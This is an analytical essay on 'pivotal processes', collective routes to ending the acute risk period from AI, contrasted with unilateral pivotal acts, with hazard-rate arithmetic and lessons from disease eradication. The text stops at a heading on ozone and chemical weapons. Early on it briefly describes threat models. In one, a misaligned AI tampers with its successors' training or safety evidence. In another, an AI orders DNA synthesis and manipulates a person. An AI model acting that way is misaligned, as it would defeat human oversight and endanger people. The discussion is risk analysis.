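# Pivotal Processes: Collective Routes to Ending the Acute Risk Period from AI

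## What a pivotal process is

A pivotal process is a set of actions by many companies, states and institutions that together make the world safe from catastrophe caused by uncontrolled AI, without any one of them imposing the change on the rest. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, introduced the term in June 2022 while arguing against an older idea in his field, the pivotal act, in which a single group uses a very powerful AI system to end the danger on its own. Critch shares most of the worry that motivates both ideas.

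### The worry

A frontier developer is a company or state body that builds the most capable AI models of its time. There are several, and their models are close in capability. In November 2026, the top two models on the capabilities index kept by Epoch AI, a research group, were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) compared that month's models on 206 professional tasks, including new ones from Google and Chinese developers. The models' abilities are uneven. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two leaders, on Epoch's own everyday work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

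A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Engineers can fix a weak one, but they might be unable to correct a far more capable one. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that engineers usually learn from failed attempts, but a failure at a dangerous level of ability might kill everyone. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI with the broad abilities of a human mind.) People can learn a good deal from weaker systems beforehand, but they would still have to get the first dangerous one right on the first try.

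In Yudkowsky's own illustration, an AI emails DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory, then persuades an unwitting person to mix the proteins that come back. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's published framework for catastrophic risks, gives a less exotic example. AI systems now do much of the work inside AI companies. A misaligned system in that position could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe, making a later catastrophe more likely.

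If one developer builds only safe systems, the others will carry on as before. Yudkowsky roughly estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. He remarks that a sponge is safe, but building one does not prevent a competitor from building something dangerous six months later. He also thinks it would not be enough for all the large developers to hold back together. As chips get cheaper and methods improve, increasingly weak actors become able to build dangerous AI, so he argues that joint restraint only delays the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere.

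Anthropic reasons similarly about itself. In earlier versions of its policy, it promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that approach in 2026, citing a "collective action problem". If one developer pauses while others go ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. The logic of this argument does not depend on who profits from it, though it is convenient for a company in the price war with OpenAI that *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) describes. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears has not yet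 arisen.

People disagree about how likely the catastrophe is. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene soon and forcefully. The case for collective action holds even if the chance is far lower, provided the danger is worth preventing and more than one developer could cause it.

### The acute risk period and the pivotal act

The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could build an AI that causes a global catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. The period can end even if dozens of groups know how to build such an AI, as long as something reliably stops them.

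Some writers use the term more broadly. The entry *Acute Risk Period* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, defines it as any period in which civilization could be destroyed, including by nuclear war. Under this definition, the period ends only when humanity has spread so far across the stars that no single act could destroy everyone. No policy could achieve that within a lifetime, whereas people could conceivably end the period in the narrower sense.

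In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) argued for treating the end of the acute risk period as a goal of its own, apart from the larger task of making AI go well. It reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. To reach one, people need a long stable period in which to improve their judgment and solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. They will do neither well if they are rushed, and every decision is rushed while the next AI project might kill everyone. So removing the immediate danger has to come first, and the large questions about the future can wait.

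At that time, MIRI expected a single project, run by a trustworthy group with a technical lead, to end the danger. The group would build an AI with only the abilities needed for a small number of engineering tasks, and completing those tasks would be enough.

A pivotal act is a single large action by one actor that ends the acute risk period. Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs", meaning destroy the chips that AI systems run on. He says that he does not advocate this and that he chose it as a mild overestimate of the power required. He also says that no gentle version exists, because stopping every other developer on Earth would take an AI powerful enough to be dangerous itself. According to the LessWrong essay *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the original definition requires a large positive difference a billion years later, and merely delaying AGI by a few years or decades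 does not qualify.

### Critch's objection

In April 2022, Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* criticized an argument he had heard from dozens of people. Its premises are that AGI could cause human extinction if its makers do not align it with great care, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. Its conclusion is that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the hardware of all the others.

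Critch accepts both premises but would change "the group allows" in the second to "the world allows". The conclusion then no longer follows, because if the world is responsible for stopping dangerous projects, the first group need not do it alone or by force. He also suggests that, well before AGI, a leading company will probably develop abilities that surprise people. The company can demonstrate them to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and those outsiders can then help bring about regulation.

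The second premise is less secure than Critch's quick agreement suggests. A commenter on his essay asked why things should end so badly if other projects survived. A safe AI in the lead might help to produce vaccines and other defences, deter attackers, or broker agreements between rivals. If defence turned out to be that strong, nobody would have to shut anything down. That depends on the balance between attack and defence with technologies that do not yet exist. The cases for a pivotal act and a pivotal process both assume that defence will be too weak.

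Most of the essay argues that an organisation that merely intends to carry out such an act makes the race worse for years before anyone has the means to end it. The organisation has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards everyone else, which spoils its relations with other institutions and in time breeds suspicion among its own staff. Employees leave, taking their knowledge of the plan with them. Competitors learn that the laboratory is willing to break into their systems or wreck their machines, and fear makes them hurry and take more risks. When the powerful AI arrives, its owners feel pressure to use it before somebody stops them.

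Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware by force in an emergency, for instance if an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible state is building one unsafely. He prefers non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, which ruin electronics and do less damage to their surroundings than explosives would. But under the heading "It matters who does things," he objects to AI developers planning to build and use such weapons themselves.

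### Act, outcome and process

Two months later, Critch developed this complaint into a set of definitions. A pivotal outcome is the safer state of the world that everybody in the debate wants. Pivotal acts and pivotal processes are two different ways to reach it.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, down to satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters is ready to shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. If one institution designed this system and imposed it on the world, that would be a pivotal act. The same system, with identical hardware, could also result from a pivotal process in which several states and companies each did a part. One firm would design the emitters and another would manufacture them, governments would install them in their own territories, and software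 makers would harden their own products. Critch uses the example only to show that the same change can come about in two ways, and leaves aside whether it would be enough to make the world safe.

The distinction therefore depends on how many parties do the work and whether they do it voluntarily, not on how drastic the result is. An emitter that destroys a data centre destroys it just as thoroughly when a dozen governments have agreed to install it. Critch's example also leaves open who would operate the network and what would happen to a country that refused to join, and Yudkowsky objected to this vagueness as soon as the essay appeared. Some cases could be mixed. A few great powers might agree on a rule among themselves and then force it on everyone else, so that a process among the powers would feel much like an act to the countries it was forced on.

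Critch claims that the distributed route is both safer and easier. He thinks it is safer because it can proceed piecemeal instead of changing the whole world at once. If the emitters had a design fault, for example, the first country to install them might discover it before others followed. The claim that it is easier is more surprising, since Critch grants that spreading a task over many actors usually makes it harder and that coordination takes effort. He thinks this case is an exception because a lone actor provokes resistance. A group that sets out to remake the world by itself alarms people who hear of it and must staff its laboratory with people willing to override other people's property and borders, while a distributed process can avoid both problems.

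Both claims compare one route with the other, and Critch supports them by reasoning about how laboratories and militaries would react, not with historical cases. Even if both claims are true, the process could still fail, as Critch acknowledges. He does not predict that humanity will solve the coordination problems involved, but argues that trying is safer and more practical than betting on a single institution.

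One commenter on his April essay described the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability. A person with unlimited technical ability could build a safe and all-powerful AI in a basement without anyone's consent, and a ruler with unlimited political ability could end the danger by decree, without special technology. Real plans need some of each, and the less they have of one, the more they need of the other. A pivotal process relies more on political ability, so it requires less of the first powerful AI and much more of governments and competing firms.

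The measures in a pivotal process must also be enough, taken together, to end the acute risk period. In the discussion under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one participant objected that people mostly do not make complex systems safer through heroic changes. Another replied that this rule of thumb does not help people recognise a real exception, and that AGI may be one. The objector then cited nuclear power plants, whose safety comes mostly from layered defences at many points in the system rather than from one strong intervention. A further comment in the thread, which applies to any collective plan, was that many proposals sound somewhat helpful but would not end the acute risk period even if people carried out all of them.

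### Five levers

MIRI, which once expected a single project to save the world, has since moved towards collective action. In 2023 it turned to policy work, explaining that the public response to ChatGPT had made meaningful regulation more likely, and perhaps also a major joint project to end the acute risk period. MIRI was still not optimistic, but it came to see persuading governments as the most viable path left.

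Those who want a collective route have five main options. Developers can adopt one another's methods for testing and containing dangerous models, which Anthropic hopes to encourage by example and through industry groups. Legislators can make these voluntary practices legally binding, with outside bodies to judge whether a developer has shown its systems to be safe. Governments can control computing power, since training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to find and count than ideas. States can make binding international agreements, the most ambitious being the worldwide halt to frontier development that MIRI (2024) wants the major powers to adopt. Finally, the institutions responsible for these measures, from regulators to treaty inspectors, can use AI to notice dangers sooner and act on them faster.

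## What a process must do to end the risk

To be enough together, those five levers must bring the danger down quickly, keep it down, and reach nearly everyone who could cause the catastrophe. These three requirements for a pivotal process follow from a simple method that economists who study catastrophes use to define "enough" precisely.

### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. To turn it into a total, cut the future into short steps. With a hazard rate h, the chance of getting through a step of length Δt is about 1 − hΔt, and the chance of getting through all the steps is the product of these factors. As the steps shrink, the product approaches

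exp(−∫h(t) dt).

The integral, or cumulative hazard, is the area under the curve of h over time. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from this formula, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works it through for AI. A hazard of 1% a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, and so an 11% chance of catastrophe. The chance is below 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once.

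Nobody has measured the hazard rate of AI, so any rate used in the formula is an illustration. The formula is useful for showing how much the total changes with the rate.

Some people would still like to regulate by the hazard rate. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes a scheme in which outside assessors would estimate the existential risk each company poses and the government would cap it at, for example, 1% a month. One company at that cap for a year would pose an 11% risk, and three such companies would together pose a risk of about 30%. For comparison, the forum post *new ai safety treaty paper out* notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is less than one chance in 10,000 a year of damage to a reactor's core, which would be a far smaller disaster than human extinction.

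### Speed

Suppose the hazard rate starts at 10% a year and a process halves it every year. The cumulative hazard over all future time is then 0.1/ln 2, or about 0.14, and the total risk is about 13%. If each halving takes five years instead, the total risk is about 51%. In both cases, the hazard starts at the same level and eventually vanishes.

That example is optimistic because it assumes the process starts working on the first day. In practice, AI may grow more dangerous while companies, legislators and diplomats are still talking. Suppose instead that the hazard rate starts at 2% a year, doubles every year, and drops to zero when the process takes effect.

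| Years until the process takes effect | Hazard rate by then (illustrative) | Total chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4% a year | 3% |
| 2 | 8% a year | 8% |
| 3 | 16% a year | 18% |
| 4 | 32% a year | 35% |
| 5 | 64% a year | 59% |

The fifth year alone adds 24 percentage points, more than the first three years combined. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) also assumes that the danger is concentrated late, in this case in the period between an AI that automates software engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months in the model, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

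How fast the hazard can fall depends partly on safety research. In the scenario of Gan's paper on risk ceilings, the most capable model would start with a monthly hazard about 57 times the cap, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Even with all of the developer's computing power devoted to this work, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. To stay ahead of its rival, the developer would have to finish within 30 months. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, and if it were only half as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the cap and the deadline.

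### Durability

Suppose a process quickly brings the hazard down to 1% a year, where it stays. The chance of catastrophe would still be 39% over fifty years and 63% over a century. People would only be managing the threat, even if the problem might look solved in any single year. To end the threat, they would have to bring the hazard close to zero.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that long-run survival is possible only if the area under the hazard curve is finite, which roughly means that the world has to keep growing safer. They conclude that permanently halting technology would fix the hazard at some level above zero, making catastrophe only a matter of time. In their example, a shock returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the century were repeated enough times, one of the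 repeats would presumably end in disaster. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero.

This is a weaker objection to a pivotal process than it seems, because the result concerns speeding up or slowing down all technologies together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also construct a case in which protective measures improve on a fixed schedule, and faster progress in everything else makes catastrophe certain when it could have been avoided. A process that slows frontier AI while medicine, computer security and alignment research continue is closer to that case.

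Still, a halt alone does not eliminate the hazard. A pause removes the danger of training the next model, but as Gan points out, the models already in use remain dangerous for as long as people run them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) similarly assume that two rival firms are both at risk whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety, and that this risk continues during a pause until safety catches up. So a pause ends the danger only if people use the time to make AI safer. This is one reason an agreement to halt needs an exit condition, a stated test for relaxing or ending it.

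Safeguards can also disappear. A 2023 American executive order required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that this oversight ended when the next president rescinded the order. If a safeguard had, say, a 5% chance of lapsing each year, it would have only about an 8% chance of lasting fifty years.

### Coverage

Some actors are able to cause the catastrophe, and a safeguard's coverage is the share of them that it binds. Suppose that ten such actors each carry an independent hazard of 2% a year. Together they carry 20%, which gives an 18% chance of catastrophe in the first year. If a process completely binds nine of them, the hazard falls to 2% a year, but the last actor alone still creates an 18% chance of catastrophe over ten years.

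The last actor outside the process may not stay alone, because costs are falling, as Yudkowsky worries, and anyone can download and run open-weight models. AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price customers pay for a given level of ability falls about fifty-fold a year, though the cost of training may not fall as fast. If the number of actors outside the process doubled every two years, one would become ten in less than seven years.

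Even a process that covers 99% of actors can leave the risk high. If a thousand groups could cause the catastrophe, ten remain outside the process and the yearly risk is back at 18%.

A rule that covers only some developers can also reduce risk less than hoped because of how the others respond. In Gan's model of racing, three developers at full speed face a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that slows all three to the pace that is jointly best for them cuts the risk to 6%. If only one slows to that pace, the other two slow somewhat and the risk falls to 57%, a reduction about 27% as large as under the common rule. In the model of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a weak safety standard can even backfire if it binds only the firms that adapt a general-purpose AI for particular uses, and not the firm that creates it.

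### Weakest link, sum or best shot

How much coverage is enough depends on how individual efforts combine. Economists had traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it, is the sum of individual contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, as when each household on an island builds the sea wall along its own land. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories search for the same vaccine and one success is enough.

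The rule affects how willing people are to contribute. Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply a weakest-link good much less than an ordinary one, and undersupply a best-shot good more. Nobody can leave the sea wall to the neighbours, because a gap in front of one house floods that house too, but a laboratory can wait for another to develop a vaccine. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly confirmed them.

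With ten independent and equally careful AI developers, the hazards add up, so a process removes a tenth of the total hazard for each developer it binds. Gan's racing model sums hazards in this way. But developers are unlikely to be equally careful. If nine careful developers each carried a hazard of 0.1% a year and a reckless one carried 20%, halving the hazards of all nine would cut the yearly risk from 18.9% to 18.5%, while halving the reckless one's would cut it to about 10%. AI safety would then be close to a weakest-link problem. Fudenberg and Koh's model is the extreme case, in which the current risk depends only on how far the most advanced firm is above the safety threshold, so a lagging firm that holds back does not lower it.

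Hirshleifer found that people neglect weakest-link goods less than other public goods, which offers some hope here. He also used this result to explain why disasters tend to bring out unselfish behaviour. But the result assumes that even the party doing the least to prevent a danger is afraid of it. A developer that thinks the danger is imaginary, or expects to make a fortune by being first, has much less reason to contribute to safety.

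If strong defence by a few actors could protect everyone, the problem would be best-shot. A commenter raised this possibility as an objection to Critch. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also thinks that an aligned superintelligence could counter new bioweapons and other emerging dangers. If such defences stopped nine out of ten catastrophes, whoever caused them, ten actors who each had a 2% chance per year of causing one would together pose no more risk than a single such actor without the defences. This would be true even if nobody restrained any of the ten, and the defences would also work against newcomers.

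Counting on a defending AI requires somebody to build it safely while others race. The defence then has to keep improving, because if the number of dangerous actors doubles every two years, the share of potential catastrophes it fails to prevent must halve every two years to keep the risk constant. Best-shot goods, which one actor can supply for everyone, are also the goods people are most tempted to leave to somebody else. Safety knowledge is perhaps the most promising case, since one laboratory could discover an alignment method and publish it for all. But the reckless developer would still have to use it, so safety would again depend on the weakest link.

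### What the arithmetic leaves out

Estimates of the danger are judgments, and they differ widely. Gan takes 75% from the AI Futures Project as the upper figure for a full-speed race and 25% from the forecasting group Samotsvety as a lower one, and notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. Uncertainty about the hazard left after a process also affects the total risk. If that hazard is equally likely to be zero or 2% a year, it averages 1%, but the risk over fifty years is 32%, compared with 39% if the hazard were known to be 1%. Each decade without a catastrophe would also be some evidence for the lower hazard.

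The formula also counts only one kind of loss. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, many of which superintelligence might cure. In his simplest model, success would raise the remaining life expectancy of people now alive from 40 years to 1,400, so launching superintelligence at once would lengthen their lives on average unless the chance of killing everyone exceeded 97%. That calculation gives no weight to future generations, and it compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety progress, a short delay is often best in his models, but the very long delay that a slow process might need rarely is.

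The assumption of independence is also doubtful. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) quotes a warning that AI agents that share components could also share vulnerabilities and failure modes. In the extreme case, all ten actors in the example rely on the same flawed method and fail together or not at all. The risk is then 2% a year instead of 18%, but binding nine of the actors would not reduce it, because the tenth has the same flaw.

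Finally, a process can change the hazard in ways its designers do not want. When safety research becomes more productive in Gan's racing model, developers respond by racing faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. Bostrom warns that a pause could drive work underground or towards less scrupulous actors. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends, or dangerous models can run on consumer hardware that nobody can govern.

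*AI Safety* (2024) takes this worry furthest, with the example of a doomed rock climber. Chalk on her hands helps her climb higher, so she has further to fall. Similarly, a safety measure might prevent the early, minor failures of AI and postpone the first serious one until the systems are much more powerful. The argument depends on the premise that she will eventually fall, so it counts against safeguards that only delay a failure, not ones that prevent it for good.

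## Ending a threat by eradication: smallpox, rinderpest and polio

Governments have worked together to eradicate a global threat at least twice. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*, and nobody catches it any more. Rinderpest, a viral cattle disease, has also been eradicated. A campaign against polio that began in 1988 has eliminated the wild virus from all but two countries. In each campaign, many governments, agencies and local health workers shared the work, as in a pivotal process, though nobody profits from a virus the way many people profit from AI.

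### The slow start against smallpox

In 1958 the Soviet delegate to the World Health Assembly, through which member states direct the World Health Organization (WHO), proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide. In 1959 the Assembly adopted a resolution to do so. The Soviet Union had already eliminated the disease within its own borders by 1936, 17 years after Russia introduced compulsory vaccination.

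*The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* describes progress under the resolution from 1959 to 1966 as limited. In 1966 the Assembly allocated $2.4 million to a stronger effort, and the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme began the next year. Smallpox was still killing 1.5 to 2 million people a year, all in developing countries.

By then the United States had joined in. In the mid-1960s President Lyndon Johnson agreed to support a programme against smallpox and measles in 18 countries of West and Central Africa. According to *Smallpox*, this followed a visit by the health minister of what is now Burkina Faso, who had learned of the new measles vaccine and wanted Africa to have it. The Cold War did not prevent this, probably because one superpower's success against smallpox did the other no harm and reduced its risk of imported cases.

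Many historians say the serious effort began with this American programme. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020) dispute this in *Re-assessing the Foundations*. They argue that years of negotiation between WHO headquarters, its regional offices and national governments had already shaped a large campaign. If they are right, the first years were less of a waste than they appear from the case numbers.

### Why vaccinating 80% was not enough

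WHO initially asked every country to vaccinate at least 80% of its population, and the arithmetic seemed to support this. Let R0 be the average number of people whom one patient infects when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune and people mix at random, each patient infects only R0(1 − p) others. The disease dies out when that number is below 1, which means that p must exceed

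1 − 1/R0.

If R0 is 5, the threshold is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. *Herd immunity* cites an estimate of 70% to 80% for smallpox, which corresponds to an R0 between about 3.3 and 5.

India reached the 80% target and still had 88,114 cases in 1973. In Central Java, a 1969 survey found that vaccinators had reached more than 95% of 23 million people, yet the region recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among the people they had missed. According to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, the likely reason is that vaccinated and unvaccinated people did not mix evenly. Five percent of 23 million is more than a million people, and many of them presumably lived near one another. With an R0 of 5, each patient in a village where only half the people are immune infects 2.5 others, even if average immunity across the region is much higher.

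WHO's expert committee responded by telling countries to aim for 100%, a target that critics scorned as impossible. Extra vaccinations often went to people who were easy to reach. Vaccinators vaccinated schoolchildren again and again, which produced high totals but left many people unprotected.

### Working outwards from each case

The smallpox programme succeeded by switching to a strategy called surveillance and containment. Trained health workers searched for new cases, isolated each patient, and traced, vaccinated and quarantined the patient's close contacts. A ring of immune people around every outbreak could stop the virus even in a country where far fewer than 80% of people were vaccinated.

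This worked partly because smallpox was unusually easy to track. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* points out that the virus infected only humans and never lay dormant in them, so it had no hidden reservoir. Patients were easy to recognise. A single dose of vaccine gave lasting protection and left a mark on the skin that showed even untrained staff whether it had worked. Illness usually began 10 to 14 days after infection, which gave teams some time to find contacts.

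According to *Smallpox Eradication*, the main difficulty in India was persuading national and state health authorities to stop relying on mass vaccination. When teams began to search villages, they found thousands of unrecorded outbreaks. At one point more than 150,000 field workers were searching for smallpox in India alone.

The last smallpox outbreak was among nomads in the Ogaden desert, which Ethiopia and Somalia were fighting over. It spread into Somalia, and health workers found more than 3,000 cases before they contained it. Ali Maow Maalin, who fell ill in the Somali port of Merca on 26 October 1977, was the last person to catch smallpox naturally. Searches continued for two more years, because an absence of reports could mean that nobody was looking. WHO declared the disease eradicated on 8 May 1980.

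### What eradication pays, and who paid for it

Rich countries eliminated smallpox at home long before it was eradicated worldwide, but they had to keep vaccinating as long as travellers could bring it back. The economist Scott Barrett builds his analysis in *Eradication versus control* (2004) on this fact. A country that only controls a disease has to vaccinate each new generation. Once the disease is gone everywhere, every country can stop vaccinating, and Barrett calls the money this saves a dividend.

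If eradication is feasible, governments should therefore either control a disease to a fairly low level or eradicate it. Keeping cases just above zero is never the best policy, because it costs nearly as much as eradication and the spending never ends. Eradication may be worth its cost when a disease has just emerged but not after it has spread, because an early campaign needs to vaccinate fewer people.

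Barrett estimates that eradicating smallpox gained the world about $1.35 billion a year, for about $100 million of international funding in total. At a discount rate of 3%, that gain, if permanent, is worth 1.35/0.03, or $45 billion, which is 450 times the cost. This ratio treats the international funding as the whole extra cost of eradicating smallpox rather than controlling it. The Center for Global Development (CGD) puts donors' spending at $98 million and adds $200 million from the countries where smallpox was still endemic. Even if all of that local spending was also extra, the gain was about 150 times the cost.

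The United States alone saved about $150 million a year on vaccination. Barrett values these savings at $5 billion, so the country would have gained far more than it spent even if it had paid the entire international cost. India gained about as much, mostly from avoided illness, at an additional cost of only about $17 million.

Money was nevertheless scarce. The United States gave more than any other country, but the programme met its needs only after others, especially Sweden, filled the gap. Barrett suggests that governments hoped others would pay, or thought it fair that they should. The benefits within each country were also spread so thinly that no group had much reason to lobby for them. In a later paper, *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007), he concludes that success was not inevitable, though theory suggests it should have been. The programme's official history, quoted in *Smallpox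 and Global Governance*, also says that success "was never a certainty".

Eradication is a weakest-link problem because it succeeds or fails in the place with the worst conditions. If the last country with the disease would gladly eliminate it once all the others had done so, the world faces what Barrett calls a coordination game, and governments need only assure one another that everyone will finish. If that country would rather live with the disease than pay to remove it, the world faces a prisoner's dilemma, and somebody has to enforce the common interest. WHO cannot do that, because its constitution lets it adopt regulations against the spread of disease but not punish states that ignore them.

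Enforcement was mostly unnecessary for eradicating smallpox. India and other poor countries wanted to eliminate the disease and had tried to do it themselves, but they failed because they lacked technical and managerial expertise. Rich countries could therefore solve the problem with money and help, and they paid only about a third of the cost of eliminating smallpox from developing countries. The same approach would not necessarily work on a government that could act but did not want to. Barrett's 2003 paper on disease eradication concludes that eradication generally "will require strong international institutions".

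### Rinderpest

The campaign against rinderpest repeated much of this history with cattle. From the 1960s, governments tried to vaccinate entire national herds every year. An early African campaign, JP15, controlled the disease but did not eradicate it, and rinderpest returned in a major epidemic. *Strategies for the Global Eradication of Peste des Petits Ruminants* attributes this partly to the campaign not doing enough to convince cattle keepers that vaccination was worthwhile. In India, mass vaccination reached only 40% to 50% of animals. Some specialists thought such partial coverage could be worse than none, because it made outbreaks harder to see without stopping the virus.

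Mass vaccination worked in most countries but failed in Ethiopia, Uganda and Sudan, where herders moved about and governments had little money. *Herd immunity* credits mass vaccination with the final result, which seems too simple for these three countries. *A Novel Integrated and Labile eHealth System for Monitoring Dog Rabies Vaccination* recounts that they then concentrated on communities known to have the disease and got rid of it within a few years. They could do so only because herders helped to identify the infected areas, so local trust was necessary.

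The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations* reports that a worldwide programme begun in 1994 aimed to stop the rinderpest virus by 2010. In 2011, ten years after the last confirmed outbreak, the two international bodies responsible for food and animal health declared the world free of the disease.

### Polio

When Barrett wrote in 2004, the polio campaign expected to reach zero cases by about 2005. More than twenty years later, wild polio is still endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan. But even in Pakistan, the campaign has cut cases from an estimated 20,000 in the early 1990s to 31 in 2025 (Herriman 2026, *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026*).

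The last few cases of polio have been hard to eliminate. In July 2026, when Pakistan had reported only three cases that year, WHO saw a "historic opportunity" to end polio there (Ahmed, *WHO sees 'historic opportunity' to end polio in Pakistan*, 2026). By 4 December the count was 12 (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026*, 2026). Afghanistan had 42 cases by 23 October, twice its total for all of 2025 (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Together, the two countries have already passed their 2025 total of 52. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) still listed 2026 as the target year for stopping transmission of the wild virus there, and the campaign will almost certainly miss it.

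Unlike smallpox, polio spreads mostly through people who don't know they are infected. The virus multiplies in the intestine and passes to others mainly through faeces, and only a few of those infected become paralysed. By the time the authorities learn of a paralysed child, many others may have carried the virus elsewhere, so health workers cannot stop it just by vaccinating the people around each patient.

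The vaccine is also less convenient. The oral version contains live, weakened poliovirus, which can circulate where few people are immune and eventually regain its ability to paralyse. WHO's target date for stopping outbreaks of the main vaccine-derived type is 2028. Barrett's economic case for eradicating polio depends on countries being able to stop using this vaccine afterwards, so outbreaks caused by the vaccine put the economic benefit at risk.

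Conflict also hinders polio eradication. Pakistan's twelfth case was in Bannu, a north-western district where insecurity has kept vaccinators from reaching some children. War alone cannot explain why polio persists, since smallpox was eradicated during a war in the Ogaden. But teams there could follow visibly ill patients and vaccinate their contacts once, whereas polio teams have to reach nearly every child repeatedly. Pakistan's third nationwide campaign of 2026, due to start on 12 December, aims to vaccinate more than 45 million children under five. Each round requires safe access and parents who are willing to let vaccinators in again.

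Neither Afghanistan nor Pakistan can eradicate polio alone. Afghan health authorities attribute this year's rise to the mass return of refugees from Pakistan, where the virus also circulates.

Polio is therefore in the position that Barrett's analysis warns against, with cases close to zero and no end to the spending. In 2003 a shortage of money forced the campaign to cancel or postpone some of its work, and by 2007 some people were proposing to settle for control instead of eradication. *Eradication versus control for poliomyelitis* (2007) responded by modeling the areas of India where the virus was then endemic, and showed the importance of maintaining or increasing vaccination until eradication was complete. India has since eliminated wild polio, which supports that advice. But *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* (Bukhari, 2026) reports that funding gaps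 still threaten the campaign. The case for finishing also depends on eradication being possible, and each missed deadline makes that a little less certain.

The polio campaign is closer to the usual outcome than the smallpox campaign was. As The New Republic notes, most eradication campaigns have failed, and smallpox was the only success until rinderpest.

### The virus stocks

The diseases declared eradicated in 1980 and 2011 have stopped spreading, but the viruses still exist. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, a photographer at the medical school in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that had come from a laboratory there. In 1996 the World Health Assembly resolved that the remaining smallpox stocks should be destroyed in 1999, but they were not destroyed by that date. The official stocks had gone to one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia, the two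 powers that had helped to end the disease.

Rinderpest virus was more widely scattered. *Rinderpest Virus Sequestration and Use in Posteradication Era* (Fournié, Beauvais and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey of 150 countries, conducted after the 2011 declaration, that found virus material in 44 laboratories in 35 countries. *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication* (Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 14 known institutions still held any by 2022. Neither count can include stocks that their owners have forgotten or hidden.

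Stopping vaccination saves money, but it also makes an escape from the remaining virus stocks more dangerous. As the vaccinated generations die, the immune share p falls towards zero, and each new smallpox patient could once again infect close to R0 other people. So the world still has to guard the stocks and keep some vaccine ready, which costs far less than vaccinating everyone.

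## Ending a threat by phase-out or ban: ozone-destroying chemicals and chemical weapons

The campaigns against ozone-destroying gases and chemical weapons resemble the problem of AI more closely than the campaign against smallpox does, because chemical companies made money from the gases and armies kept the weapons in case they needed them. Governments have phased out nearly all of the gases and destroyed every chemical weapon that countries declared under the ban, although some people cheated in both cases.

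### From a hypothesis to a treaty

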